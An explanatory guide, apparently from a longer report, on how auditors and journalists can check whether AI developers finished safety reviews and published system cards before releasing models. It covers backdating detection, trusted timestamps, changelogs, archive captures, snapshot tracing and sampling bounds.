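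Companies also need a way to make urgent repairs. If a payment system fails at 3 a.m., an engineer may fix it with a manager's permission over the phone and complete the paperwork the next day. Auditors usually accept this retroactive approval if the company's rules allow it, the emergency was real, and the paperwork arrived on time. The Government Accountability Office's 2009 manual for auditing federal computer systems lists the documentation and approval of emergency changes as a separate item to check. Auditors also look at how many changes were handled as emergencies. If a third were, staff are probably using the label to avoid the normal process.

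Most of this carries over to model releases. The auditor should start from the deployment logs and work back to the sign-offs, because an auditor who starts from forty sign-offs won't find a forty-first model that never had one. The snapshot identifier in each sign-off should match the one in the deployment log, just as IT auditors match the tested code to the installed code. Sampling is less useful here because a developer releases far fewer models than it makes software changes, so the auditor can usually check every release.

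The emergency route mostly doesn't apply to releasing a more capable model, because a competitor's launch is not an emergency like a broken payment system. A company might reasonably switch customers back to an older, already reviewed snapshot at night, or tighten a filter, and document the approval the next morning. But even OpenAI's fast-track procedure, which is for a risk of severe harm that develops suddenly, speeds up the Safety Advisory Group's processing of a report and doesn't postpone it until after a release.

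An auditor should also distinguish approval of a software change from approval to release a model on safety grounds. For models with "High" capability, OpenAI's security practices include a formal process for authorising, testing and approving changes before deployment, so a launch may well have an ordinary change ticket. An engineering manager who approves that ticket confirms that the software is ready to run, but may have no authority to decide whether the model is safe to release.

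### How backdating comes to light

The best-known research on backdating concerns stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. That price is usually the market price on the day of the grant, so an executive gains if the company pretends it made the grant on an earlier day when the shares were cheaper. People outside the company can see the share prices but don't see the grant being made.

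Erik Lie, a finance professor, compared share returns before and after the recorded dates of almost 6,000 stock option grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005). For grants that didn't follow a fixed schedule, prices tended to fall before the date and rise after it. Executives arranging grants just before good news about their own company might explain part of this. But Lie found the same pattern in the part of the returns that he could predict from movements in the whole market. Executives can't normally foresee those movements, so he concluded that companies had picked at least some of the dates afterwards.

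A change in the law then allowed a better test. Until 2002, companies could often report a grant after the end of the financial year, sometimes more than a year after making it. From 29 August 2002, they had to report it within two business days. Randall Heron and Lie compared grants before and after the change in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (2007). The pattern was much weaker under the new rule. It disappeared for grants reported within one day and tended to be stronger the longer companies took to report. Backdating easily explains why the delay mattered so much, which good timing by executives wouldn't explain.

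In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), Heron and Lie estimated how common this manipulation was between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they subtracted the share return over the 20 trading days before it from the return over the 20 trading days after it. Without manipulation, the result should be positive about as often as negative. Suppose 615 of 1,000 grants have a positive result and 385 a negative one. If grants that weren't manipulated split evenly, they account for about 385 of the positive results too. The remaining 230 positive results suggest that companies manipulated about 23% of the grants.

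That was their estimate for unscheduled grants before the two-day rule. Afterwards it fell to 10%, with about 20% for grants that companies reported late and 7% for those they reported on time. Heron and Lie also estimated that 29% of companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive. These figures include other kinds of manipulation besides backdating, and they can't prove that any particular company backdated a grant.

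The statistical method is unlikely to work for safety reviews, because an AI developer has too few releases and there is no equivalent of the share price to show which date would have been convenient. If every sign-off was dated exactly one day before release, that could mean backdating, or that the company always holds its final meeting the day before a launch. The filing rule is more useful. Backdating requires a delay between the event and someone independent seeing the record, so a company could send every sign-off to its internal auditors or an outside assessor within two business days. A shorter limit would be better, because two days is long enough to hide a sign-off that came a day late.

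Proof that a particular record was backdated usually comes from inconsistencies between documents. Minutes dated 27 February may cite a test that finished on 3 March, or a backup from 28 February may lack a file that supposedly existed by then. In its annual report for 2006, Apple disclosed that its records showed a special board meeting on 19 October 2001 approving a grant of 7.5 million options to Steve Jobs. The meeting never took place, and the company didn't finalise the grant until 18 December. An auditor who relied on the minutes alone would have accepted the October date.

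### Trusted timestamps and published hashes

When a company makes the record, it can protect itself against such suspicions with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to make another file with the same hash. A hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, so the company can share the hash without sharing the sign-off. If the approval is very short, the company needs to add random text to it first, because an outsider might otherwise guess the wording and check the guess against the hash.

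To get a trusted timestamp, the company sends the hash of the sign-off file to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the current time, signs both with its digital key, and returns the signed timestamp. An auditor can then hash the sign-off in the company's files and compare the result with the hash in the timestamp. If they match and the service's signature is valid, that exact file existed by the stated time. The auditor has to trust the service's clock and the security of its key, but not the company.

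Publishing the hash somewhere the company can't alter has a similar effect. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing a hash every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, so anyone who wanted to change its records secretly would have had to change every copy of the newspaper. A hash on the company's own website is much weaker evidence unless outsiders keep copies. ConductAtlas shows a 64-character string, the length of a SHA-256 hash, beside each version of OpenAI's Safety Standards page. If the strings are SHA-256 hashes, anyone with the exact file that ConductAtlas used could check that nobody had altered it.

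A timestamp shows that a file existed by a given time, but not when someone wrote it. If the company's sign-off has a timestamp from 27 February, the company can show that the file existed before the model's release on 2 March. A timestamp from 5 March doesn't prove that the sign-off was late, because the company might have written it on 27 February and timestamped it later. A timestamp also doesn't prove that there was only one version, since a company could timestamp both an approval and a rejection and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the company can number its decisions and have an outsider keep the full list of hashes, so that an auditor can ask for every file on the list.

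These records don't show that the review was any good, or that the person who approved the model had the authority to do so. Timestamping the reports that went to the committee, as well as its decision, does help. If a 200-page report was finished only an hour before the approval, the auditor has good reason to ask what the committee had read.

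## Public records that show when a model became available

The journalist in the March example can't ask for timestamps on a sign-off, but she can usually find out when customers first got the model. New models appear on many dated public pages, including announcements, developer changelogs, and the websites of companies that resell access. Companies write these pages to tell customers what they can use now, so a correct date on one of them may refer to something other than the release.

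### Announcements and changelogs

An announcement normally gives an exact date, but the company may give people access on different days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, and that ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Astra's release date is therefore probably 3 September, but the announcement doesn't show when everyone else got access.

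A dated post from someone who has used a model gives a latest possible date for its release, and is stronger evidence if it includes the model's identifier. A post from someone who hasn't used the model is much weaker evidence. For example, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's rollout plan in *GPT‑6 Astra* on 3 September but added that he hadn't tried the model yet. He may not have had access or time.

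Changelogs, which are dated lists of changes to a company's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model), are often more precise. Google's changelog gives 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 May for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 21 July for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. However, a changelog for developers may leave out earlier access through the company's own products. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI's *Changelog* dates its arrival in the API to 24 February. A system card published on 20 February for a model with these dates would appear four days early by the changelog, even though it came 15 days after launch.

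The date of an entry can also be later than the change it describes. The 20 October 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describes two web search controls that had applied since 6 and 14 October. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's developer pages, shows a longer delay of about nine weeks. On 1 October it recorded that Google's pages now gave 28 July as the shutdown date of one model. Sometimes developers find no entry at all. In the title of a December 2024 thread on Google's developer forum, listed among the related threads under a post by Rakibul_Hasan2 (2026), a user complained that Google had published an experimental Gemini model without updating the changelog.

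Companies can also rewrite old entries. Anthropic's notes for September 2026 describe new models as available on "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)". The words in brackets distinguish that service from one that Anthropic manages itself, which it launched only on 22 October, so someone probably added them later. The edit is harmless, but it means the current page isn't reliable evidence of what customers could read in September.

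The update notice on a page can itself be out of date. One European copy of AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* gives 26 November 2025 as its latest update, directly above an entry that mentions Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. Bedrock is the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models. AWS follows better practice in the main edition, where it lists a correction to its page on Claude Sonnet 5. AWS calls such pages "model cards", but they are technical pages for customers, not safety reports from the models' developers.

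Independent trackers help to catch late or altered entries. For Claude Fable 5.2, Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* records both Anthropic's date, 9 November 2026, and the date Releasebot first saw the entry, 10 November. Comparing the two dates would reveal an entry that was added three weeks after its stated date. But trackers read dates automatically and can get them badly wrong. Releasebot's *Gemini Release Notes* gives 2 April 2026 as the date of a Google post about an audio model, but the model appears to be the one in Google's changelog for 12 December 2025.

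### Identifiers, model lists and aliases

Some model identifiers contain a date, which can be earlier than the release date. Anthropic calls it a snapshot date, meaning that it identifies a version of the model, which the company can release to customers later. In 2025 Anthropic listed a model as claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 but announced it five days after that date, on 24 February. A presentation on Speaker Deck (2025) also gives 24 February as the model's launch date on Bedrock. The same presentation lists 25 September 2025 as the launch date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that model's identifier contains 29 September. The earlier date is probably a typing error, and a good reason not to rely on a secondhand table alone.

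Newer identifiers may not include a date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 has referred to one fixed snapshot. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same format but is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic said in its 2025 documentation that it usually moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so someone who tested only the alias could date the release up to a week late.

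Developers can also request a list of models from the API, and each entry includes a date. Anthropic's *Get a Model* defines the "created_at" field as the time of release. The "created" field in OpenAI's *List models* is precise to the second, but it records when the model was created, which could be well before anyone outside the company could use it.

Anthropic's release date field can look more precise than it is. Its example for Claude Opus 5 gives midnight UTC on 24 July 2026, but the time is almost certainly just zeros added to a date. Converting it to California time would move the release to 23 July. When Anthropic doesn't know the release date, it may enter an "epoch value", typically 1 January 1970, which is easy to recognize as a placeholder.

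Deprecation tables list when a company plans to withdraw its models. They are better evidence of which versions were in service than of when each became available, and the planned dates change. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* recorded that Microsoft had added or revised many dates in its table of OpenAI models in March and April 2026. Some cloud pages give both release and retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a release on 19 May 2026 and retirement no earlier than 19 May 2027.

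When a company withdraws a model, the old name can become an alias for another model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending API requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google Cloud's page still lists gemini-3.5-flash as available under its own name, so the same identifier apparently leads to different models on different Google services. Google had made a similar change in March, when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed the name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and it told developers both times.

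OpenAI's alias chat-latest gives developers the model that ChatGPT currently uses. The company's changelog records updates to the alias on 24 June and 6 August 2026, but neither entry identifies the new snapshot. Readers can therefore tell when the model changed, but not which system card, if any, describes the new version.

The system around a model can change while the model's identifier stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each identifier but may change the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) or the software that directs requests. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI made a small repair to the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, which it published without changing the model's name. A similar change to a safety classifier could affect how far a published test result still applies.

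### Cloud partners, apps and code repositories

A cloud company's release notes show when its own customers got a model, which may be weeks from the developer's release date. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it as generally available on 18 September, 37 days later. AWS warns customers that its lifecycle dates for models on Bedrock may differ from the developer's. An entry may also cover only one product. On 23 November, Google Cloud announced a preview of Gemini 4 Neon in its CodeMender tool, but that announcement doesn't show when customers first got the model elsewhere.

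The dates in a partner's notes are most useful when they are earlier than the developer's own. If a partner's notes show customers using a model on 28 February, but the developer announced it on 2 March, the earlier date needs an explanation.

App stores publish the date of each new version of an app, which shows when people could install it. A model or feature may become available on a different date. Chat apps mostly run their models on the company's servers, so the company can change the model without updating the app. An update can also contain a feature that stays switched off for months until someone turns on its feature flag. The app's release notes are usually a better source. Anthropic's list Claude Sonnet 5.5 under 28 September 2026, the same date as its notes for developers. But even release notes may describe a gradual change, as when Anthropic introduced API credits for subscribers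 "over a few days".

For models with published weights, Hugging Face keeps a history of commits, which are saved changes to the files. A commit may be older than the release, because a company can upload the files to a private page and make it public later. The commit's date may also come from the uploader's own computer, and owners can compress the history, which removes older commits. The first public comment or outside copy is often better evidence that people could download the files.

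Other people's code can also supply a date. On 17 February 2026, *feat(provider/anthropic): add support for new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* (felixarntz, 2026) added that model to a programming toolkit and linked to Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement can't be later than that day. A model's name in code doesn't by itself prove the model was available, because programmers sometimes add support before anyone can use the model.

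### How archive captures narrow a date

Web archives save copies of pages and record when they made each one. The Internet Archive puts this time in the copy's address, so a copy of Anthropic's app release notes made on 1 June 2026 at 18:33:47 has 20260601183347 in its address. If the company later changes its page, the copy stays the same.

An outsider can estimate when an item was added to a page by finding the last capture without it and the first capture with it. For example, Tech Dev Notes saved a copy of Google's changelog on 26 June 2026 at 14:03 UTC, when the newest entry was from 24 June and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wasn't listed. Its record from 21 July at 16:03 UTC includes the model, so Google must have added the entry during the 25 days and two hours between them.

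Google's own date, 21 July, falls within that period. The later capture shows that Google had published the entry by shortly after 9 a.m. in California that day, so it did not add the entry in August and backdate it. The earlier capture is too old to narrow the period much. A copy from 20 July without the entry would have narrowed it to about a day, so watchdogs who expect a release should save the relevant pages every day beforehand.

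These limits apply to the changelog entry, and the model may have become available earlier if Google was slow to document it. Dating access directly requires trying the model. A failed request on Monday and a successful one on Tuesday would show when that account got access, though a staged rollout may have reached others first. An item missing from an archived capture can be an error, because archives sometimes fail to save parts of a page that load separately. Checking that the rest of the list is there helps rule this out.

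The same method works for a system card. If an archive saved the company's list of cards on the release day and the card wasn't on it, the card was probably late. An outsider should also look for captures of the file's own address, because the card may have been online before the list linked to it.

### Google's month-only model cards

Archive captures are particularly important for Google because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, prints only a month and a year on its model cards. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is marked "Published: February 2026." The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and the web page *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) also give only a month and a year. The table compares these dates with the release dates in Google's API changelog.

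| Model | Release in the API | Date on the card | When the card could have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | February 2026 | From 18 days before release to 9 days after |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | May 2026 | From 18 days before release to 12 days after |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | July 2026 | From 20 days before release to 10 days after |

If the printed months are right, none of the three cards was more than 12 days late. But a reader can't tell from the cards whether Google published any of them on time, as a rule like California's requires. Google also reserves the right to update its cards and doesn't print a separate date for revisions. A journalist who found that a card was missing on release day could write that it was late, but if she only had the card, she would have to write that it was unknown whether the card or the model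 came out first.

A PDF's metadata, the hidden information stored in the file, may narrow the range of possible publication dates. It often includes creation and modification dates, which normally come from the clock of the computer that made the file. If that clock was right, the company can't have published the file before its creation date, but it could have published it weeks later or used it to replace an earlier PDF at the same address. Many web servers also report when the current copy of a file last changed, but if the company has replaced the file, that date won't show when the earlier version appeared.

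One link in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card includes a tracking code of the sort that analytics software adds to addresses in a web browser. The code contains an encoded time, 16:17 UTC on 19 February 2026, which was the model's release day. Whoever prepared the file presumably copied the link at or after that time, so this version of the card was finished that day at the earliest. Google may have posted an earlier version without the link, so the link doesn't prove that the card was late.

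A link in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card contains a similar code, for 16:24 UTC on 15 May, four days before the release. This code is much less useful, because staff may have been working on the card on 15 May and published it on 19 May or later. Like a creation date, it gives only the earliest time the card could have been published. Finding the latest possible time still requires an archive capture.

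### Correct dates for the wrong model

Even with the right dates for the model and its card, the journalist may not know whether the card describes the model that customers used. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how far outsiders can check this. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also looked at seven hosts, such as Bedrock, that serve models from several developers.

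The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, such as whether a customer can keep using one snapshot and whether the company announces changes in behaviour. It has four separate questions for hosts. One researcher scored all the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 rows of evidence. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

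The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine use identifiers that include a version or date, but only five document a snapshot that customers can select and keep. Only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven publish numerical safety results, so the low scores don't mean developers aren't testing their models. None gave outsiders a way to trace a model they were using to an evaluation of that exact model.

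The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it doesn't specify which dated API snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. The uncertainty is greater for chatbots. Seven of the developers run a chatbot alongside their API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

This undermines the comparison of dates even if every date is correct. In the March example, suppose the company approves a snapshot on 27 February and releases it with its card on 2 March. If the company then points the alias at a later, unreviewed snapshot on 20 March and leaves the old card in place, the public dates still look in order. The concern is realistic, since DeepSeek's changelog documents ten releases in 19 months under the same name, deepseek-chat. An outsider who matches a card to a model by name alone should therefore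 report that the dates are in order for the name, and leave open whether they are for the snapshot.

The finding that no developer allows full tracing depends on how much proof one demands. Anthropic comes closest, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to one fixed snapshot. A reader who trusts Anthropic can therefore match at least most of the card's results to that snapshot, though some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic a zero for tracing, because nobody outside the company can verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the card. That score seems right for an independent check, but it understates how well Anthropic's customers can match a model to its card.

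A co-author audited the evidence behind the scores but didn't score the companies again, so the study doesn't measure how often two scorers would agree. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The average is slightly off as a percentage because two of the companies have no comparable chatbot and could earn only 35 points. Averaging the nine companies' percentages gives 45.0%. Abraham and Bucknall at one point describe claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias, which Anthropic's documentation contradicts, and they give the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as both three and four. These errors don't affect the finding on tracing. The study covers only what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company swapped its models or skipped a review.

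Outsiders could try to check whether the model they can use matches the one described in the system card by rerunning the card's tests. However, six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Similar results also wouldn't prove that the two snapshots are identical.

The host Replicate identifies each deployed version of a model by a hash of its contents, which Abraham and Bucknall cite as evidence that better tracing is technically possible. A developer could print the hash of the tested snapshot in its system card. This would help less with a model whose weights are secret, because customers can't calculate the hash themselves. Someone with access to the company's servers would have to confirm that the deployed model's hash matches the card's.

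## Matching the dates and classifying the gaps

Comparing three dates for one model takes two subtractions. Comparing them for every model a company released in a year takes longer, because someone has to find all the releases, match each to the right snapshot, and decide how to handle vague or missing dates. An internal auditor can do every step below, and a journalist can do most of them.

1. List every release in the period, starting from the production logs. Add any model that appears in public changelogs, cloud partners' notes or announcements but not in the logs.
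2. Match each release to the snapshot that customers used, and give each snapshot its own row. If access came in stages, record each stage and mark the earliest one that the rule covers.
3. Collect the release, review completion and publication dates. For each one, write down the earliest and latest it could be, and the document that supports it.
4. Convert everything to one time zone, and keep the hours and minutes where they exist.
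5. Calculate the two gaps defined below.
6. Classify the review as finished before release, finished after release, or undetermined. Classify the system card separately as on time, late or undetermined.
7. Investigate every row that isn't clearly in order, and ask the company about it.
8. Report on the whole list, including the releases that were in order.

The list shouldn't start from the company's register of reviews, because a model released without a review may not appear there. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, illustrates the same problem in accounting. An auditor looking for sales that a company left out of its books can't find them by checking the recorded sales, and might start from shipping documents instead.

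The logs need checking too. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who rely on a company's own data to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. Suppose an engineer exports a list of 13 models from the logs, but the public changelog shows 14. The engineer may have filtered one out by accident, but the auditor has to find the reason before going further. It would be better for the auditor to run the export.

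Times are easy to convert if the logs make the time zone clear. CSF Tools' *03.03.07* reproduces a requirement from NIST, the US standards agency, that time stamps in audit records use UTC or make the difference from UTC clear. Dates typed by people are harder to convert. If "2 March" could be in either UTC or California time, it covers 32 hours, from 00:00 UTC on 2 March to 08:00 UTC on 3 March.

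### Two gaps and six orders

The two gaps are:

- review gap = release date − review completion date
- publication gap = publication date − release date

A negative review gap means customers had the model before the review finished, while a positive publication gap means the system card came out after the model. The signs are easy to mix up because a positive number is good for the review gap but bad for the publication gap. In the March example, a sign-off on 5 March gives a review gap of −3 days, and a sign-off on 27 February gives +3. The publication gap is +14 days either way.

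Adding the two gaps gives the time from the end of the review to the publication of the card, since the release date cancels out. If the sum is negative, the company published the card before it finished the review. The table lists the six possible orders of the three dates, assuming they all belong to the same snapshot.

| Order of events | Review gap | Publication gap | Sum | What the order supports |
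|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, card, release | + | − | + | The review finished before release and the card was on time |
| Review, release, card | + | + | + | The review finished before release, but the card was late |
| Card, review, release | + | − | − | The review finished before release and the card was on time, but the card came out before the final decision |
| Card, release, review | − | − | − | The release came before the end of the review, although the card was on time |
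| Release, review, card | − | + | + | The release came before the end of the review, and the card was late |
| Release, card, review | − | + | − | The release came before the end of the review, and the card was late but still came out before the final decision |

When the sum is negative, any claim in the card that the review had finished was false when the card was posted. This can be fairly harmless if the company posts the card on Friday, approves the model on Monday and releases it on Tuesday. But it suggests that whoever posted the card expected the committee to approve the model.

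Medical researchers use a similar comparison. Researchers running a clinical trial are supposed to enter it in a public registry before the first participant enrols, so that they can't quietly change what they are measuring once results come in. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, sorted 108 published trials by the order of enrolment, registration and submission to a journal. Only 33 (31%) were registered before anyone enrolled. Harriman and Patel also separated trials registered late but before submission from those registered after it. The submission date is useful because researchers who register after submission may be doing so only because the journal asked.

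### Dates that fall on the same day

A spreadsheet sorted by date will put one of two same-day events above the other, even if nobody knows which came first. *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (2022), a guide to preparing company records for analysis, warns about this and suggests leaving such events unordered.

Other fields have conventions for events that fall on the same date. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* adopts the World Health Organization's definition, which counts a trial as registered on time even if it is registered on the day its first participant enrols. That would be too generous for a safety review, because a company could release a model in the morning and approve it in the evening. If the review and the release share a date, the auditor should use the recorded times to order them, or classify the order as undetermined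 if the records show no times.

A tie is less serious for the system card, and the auditor can simply report that the card and the model came out on the same day. Whether that was soon enough depends on the wording of the rule, such as "concurrently" in California's law.

It also helps to decide in advance which event counts. The trial-registration study accepted either the date researchers submitted a registration or the date the registry posted it, and only one registry reported the submission date. A system card's publication date is the day it was made public, even if the company points to the day its staff sent the card to the web team.

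### Treating uncertain dates as intervals

The evidence often only narrows a date to a range. Two archive captures may put a release between 1 and 4 March, or an email may show that a committee decided "earlier this week". *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) treats one event as certainly earlier than another only if the first event's latest possible time is before the second's earliest possible time. If the two ranges overlap, the order is unknown.

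For a release and its review, the rule works like this:

- The release certainly came first if the latest possible release is earlier than the earliest possible review completion.
- The release certainly did not come first if the earliest possible release is no earlier than the latest possible review completion.
- In all other cases the order is undetermined.

For the release between 1 and 4 March, if the review finished on 5 or 6 March, the release came first, and the auditor has a certain exception without knowing either date exactly. If the review finished between 26 and 28 February, the release was in order. If it finished between 3 and 6 March, the auditor can't tell which came first, because the review gap could be anything from −5 days (release on 1 March, completion on 6 March) to +1 day (release on 4 March, completion on 3 March). A case is undetermined whenever the possible gaps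 include both negative and positive numbers.

The spreadsheet should store a date without a time as a range from the start of the day to the end. If someone enters "2 March" for both events and treats each as a single point in time, the earliest release equals the latest completion, and the rule wrongly clears the company.

As Pegoraro and colleagues point out, a range doesn't show which of its values are more likely. Most of the values from −5 to +1 are negative, meaning the release came first, but that alone doesn't make a negative gap more likely. The committee may always meet on Tuesdays, for example, which would make one date far more likely than the rest. Without evidence of that kind, the auditor should leave the case undetermined.

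Pegoraro and colleagues also allow for logged events that may never have happened. This is useful when a meeting has minutes but may not have taken place, as in the case of Apple's stock options. The auditor then sets the latest possible completion to "never" and can't clear the release until someone shows that the meeting was real.

If an internal auditor looks everywhere for a sign-off and finds none, the PCAOB in most cases counts the item as a deviation from the rule. It also acknowledges that a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. The auditor should therefore list the release as an exception, but separately from those where the records prove that the release came before the sign-off. The same applies if the order is still undetermined after a full search. A journalist without access to the records hasn't made such a search, so for her a missing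 sign-off date leaves the order undetermined and is not an exception.

### When the review date is unknown

Outsiders can still sometimes work out that a review finished in time. If the company published a system card on 27 February that truthfully reported a finished safety review, and released the model on 2 March, the review ended at least three days before release. In general, **if a truthful card reports a finished review and is published by the time of release, the review also finished by then**.

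This depends on the card being accurate and describing the snapshot that customers received. It also depends on "review" including the decision to release the model, not just the tests.

The date of a card published after the release doesn't show whether the review finished before the release, and a later card leaves a wider range of possible review dates. In the March example, the card appeared on 16 March. If it truthfully reports a finished review, the review ended by then, but the sign-off could have been on 27 February or 5 March.

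The company might instead claim more specifically in the card that the review finished before release. If that is true, the two happened in the right order, but the reader is relying on the company's claim rather than on the dates.

A system card can occasionally prove that a model was released before its safety review finished. If the card includes a test that ended on 4 March, and the company's framework required that test before sign-off, the review can't have finished before 4 March, so a release on 2 March came first. The journalist would need to be sure that the test was a condition of release, because many companies keep testing models after launch.

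### Six invented releases

The table shows how the method might work for an invented developer that released six snapshots in the first half of 2026. The release, completion and publication dates are in UTC, and the gaps are in days unless the table gives hours.

| Snapshot | Release | Review completion | System card | Review gap | Publication gap | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 15 January | 12 January | 14 January | +3 | −1 | In order |
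| Birch | 10 February | 17 February | 19 February | −7 | +9 | Release before review |
| Cedar | 5 March | 9 March | 6 March | −4 | +1 | Retroactive approval |
| Dogwood | 3 April | 9 April | 10 April | −6 | +7 | Backdating |
| Elm | 11 May | None | 8 May | None | −3 | Approval for a different snapshot |
| Fir | 9 June | 9 or 10 June | 11 June | −13 to +11 hours | +2 | Undetermined |

Ash's dates are straightforward. The committee approved the snapshot on 12 January, the card went up on 14 January, and customers got access on 15 January.

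The committee approved Birch on 17 February, and the company announced it on 19 February. But production logs show that a partner's paying customers had been using it since 10 February. The committee thought it was approving a future launch, so the late approval was unintentional. Customers had the model for nine days without a public card, including seven days before the committee approved it.

The committee knew that Cedar was already in use. Its minutes carry the true date, 9 March, and record that a product team launched the model early. The two gaps add up to −3, so the card came out three days before the sign-off and was wrong if it described the review as finished.

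Dogwood's sign-off is dated 1 April, which would give a comfortable review gap of +2. However, it cites a test that finished on 8 April, and the file's version history starts on 9 April. Those dates could also fit a late write-up of a real decision, with the test result added for completeness, but an email exchange rules that out. On 9 April a manager asked a colleague to "put the 1st on it", and the colleague replied that nobody had decided anything before that day.

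The committee signed off Elm on 4 May, a week before release, but the sign-off was for a snapshot from April. The developer trained the model further and released the new snapshot on 11 May. The committee's chair confirms that nobody considered whether the approval covered the new snapshot. The snapshot that customers used has no review completion date, so we can't calculate a review gap, and the release is an exception.

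Fir was released at 18:10 UTC on 9 June, or 11:10 a.m. in California, according to its logs. The sign-off is dated 9 June in California time but doesn't include a time of day. That date runs from 07:00 UTC on 9 June to 07:00 UTC on 10 June, so the committee may have approved Fir anywhere from about eleven hours before the release to almost thirteen hours after it. The auditor should look for an email or calendar entry before reporting, since either would probably show which came first.

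The release certainly came first in four of the six cases and possibly in a fifth, so it makes sense to report both numbers. Pegoraro and colleagues similarly calculate the best and worst results that a set of uncertain records allows.

A less careful check, which matched models by name and compared announced launch dates with the dates typed on the sign-offs, would have missed most of this. It would have shown gaps of three days for Ash, two each for Birch and Dogwood, and seven for Elm, with both events on the same date for Fir. It would have caught only Cedar, where the committee was honest about what it had done.

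The auditor should also go back to Ash after finding Dogwood's backdated sign-off. The PCAOB calls for a broader look after a deliberate irregularity than after an honest error. If the manager who backdated the sign-off also kept the record for Ash, Ash's clean result needs independent support.

### Why to test every release

Most AI developers release few enough models that an auditor can check them all. The PCAOB says it may be right to test everything when, for example, there are only a few items of large value, when the risk is significant and other methods don't provide enough evidence, or when the auditor can automate the test. Model releases fit the first case and arguably all three. If one of a company's 20 releases came before its review, a random sample of ten would miss it half the time.

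Suppose an auditor nevertheless takes a random sample of 20 releases from a long list and finds no exceptions. If the true share of exceptions is p, the chance that all 20 are in order is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so the upper 95% bound is about 14%. If more than 14% of the company's releases were exceptions, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. The auditor can't say that there were no exceptions, or even that they were rare. If one release in ten was an exception, the sample would still come back clean about 12% of the time.

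Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this standard formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug studies in which no patient has a bad reaction, and they caution against concluding from such a study that the treatment is harmless. With 60 clean items, the bound falls to about 4.9%. This agrees with the PCAOB's example, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items can accept that the true rate is probably no higher than 5%.

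Even the 14% figure needs assumptions that rarely hold for model releases:

- The auditor has to draw the sample at random from a complete list. If the company picked the 20 releases, the result shows little about the others. If the auditor picked the most suspicious ones, that may be a good way to find exceptions, but PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project the result to the rest.
- The formula treats releases as independent, with the same chance of an exception each time. In practice, exceptions probably cluster, for instance when a competitor is about to launch or a company has just changed its approval process.
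- The list has to be much longer than the sample. If a company made only 25 releases and a random 20 were clean, the formula is too pessimistic. Two exceptions would both have escaped the sample only about 3% of the time, so the auditor could say with 95% confidence that there was at most one. But it would be simpler to check the other five.
- All 20 releases have to be clearly in order. An undetermined release is not a clean one.

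Sampling makes more sense for small changes that a developer makes hundreds of times a year, such as filter updates. Testing every model release gives an exact count of past exceptions, apart from any undetermined cases, but doesn't guarantee that the next release will be in order.

### Innocent explanations to rule out

A negative review gap is often a mistake in the comparison. Before reporting an exception, the auditor should check whether:

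- The early users were outside safety testers or the company's own staff. Employee accounts can look like customer accounts in a log.
- The model was on the production servers but switched off. The first request from a customer is better evidence of release than the time when an engineer installed the files.
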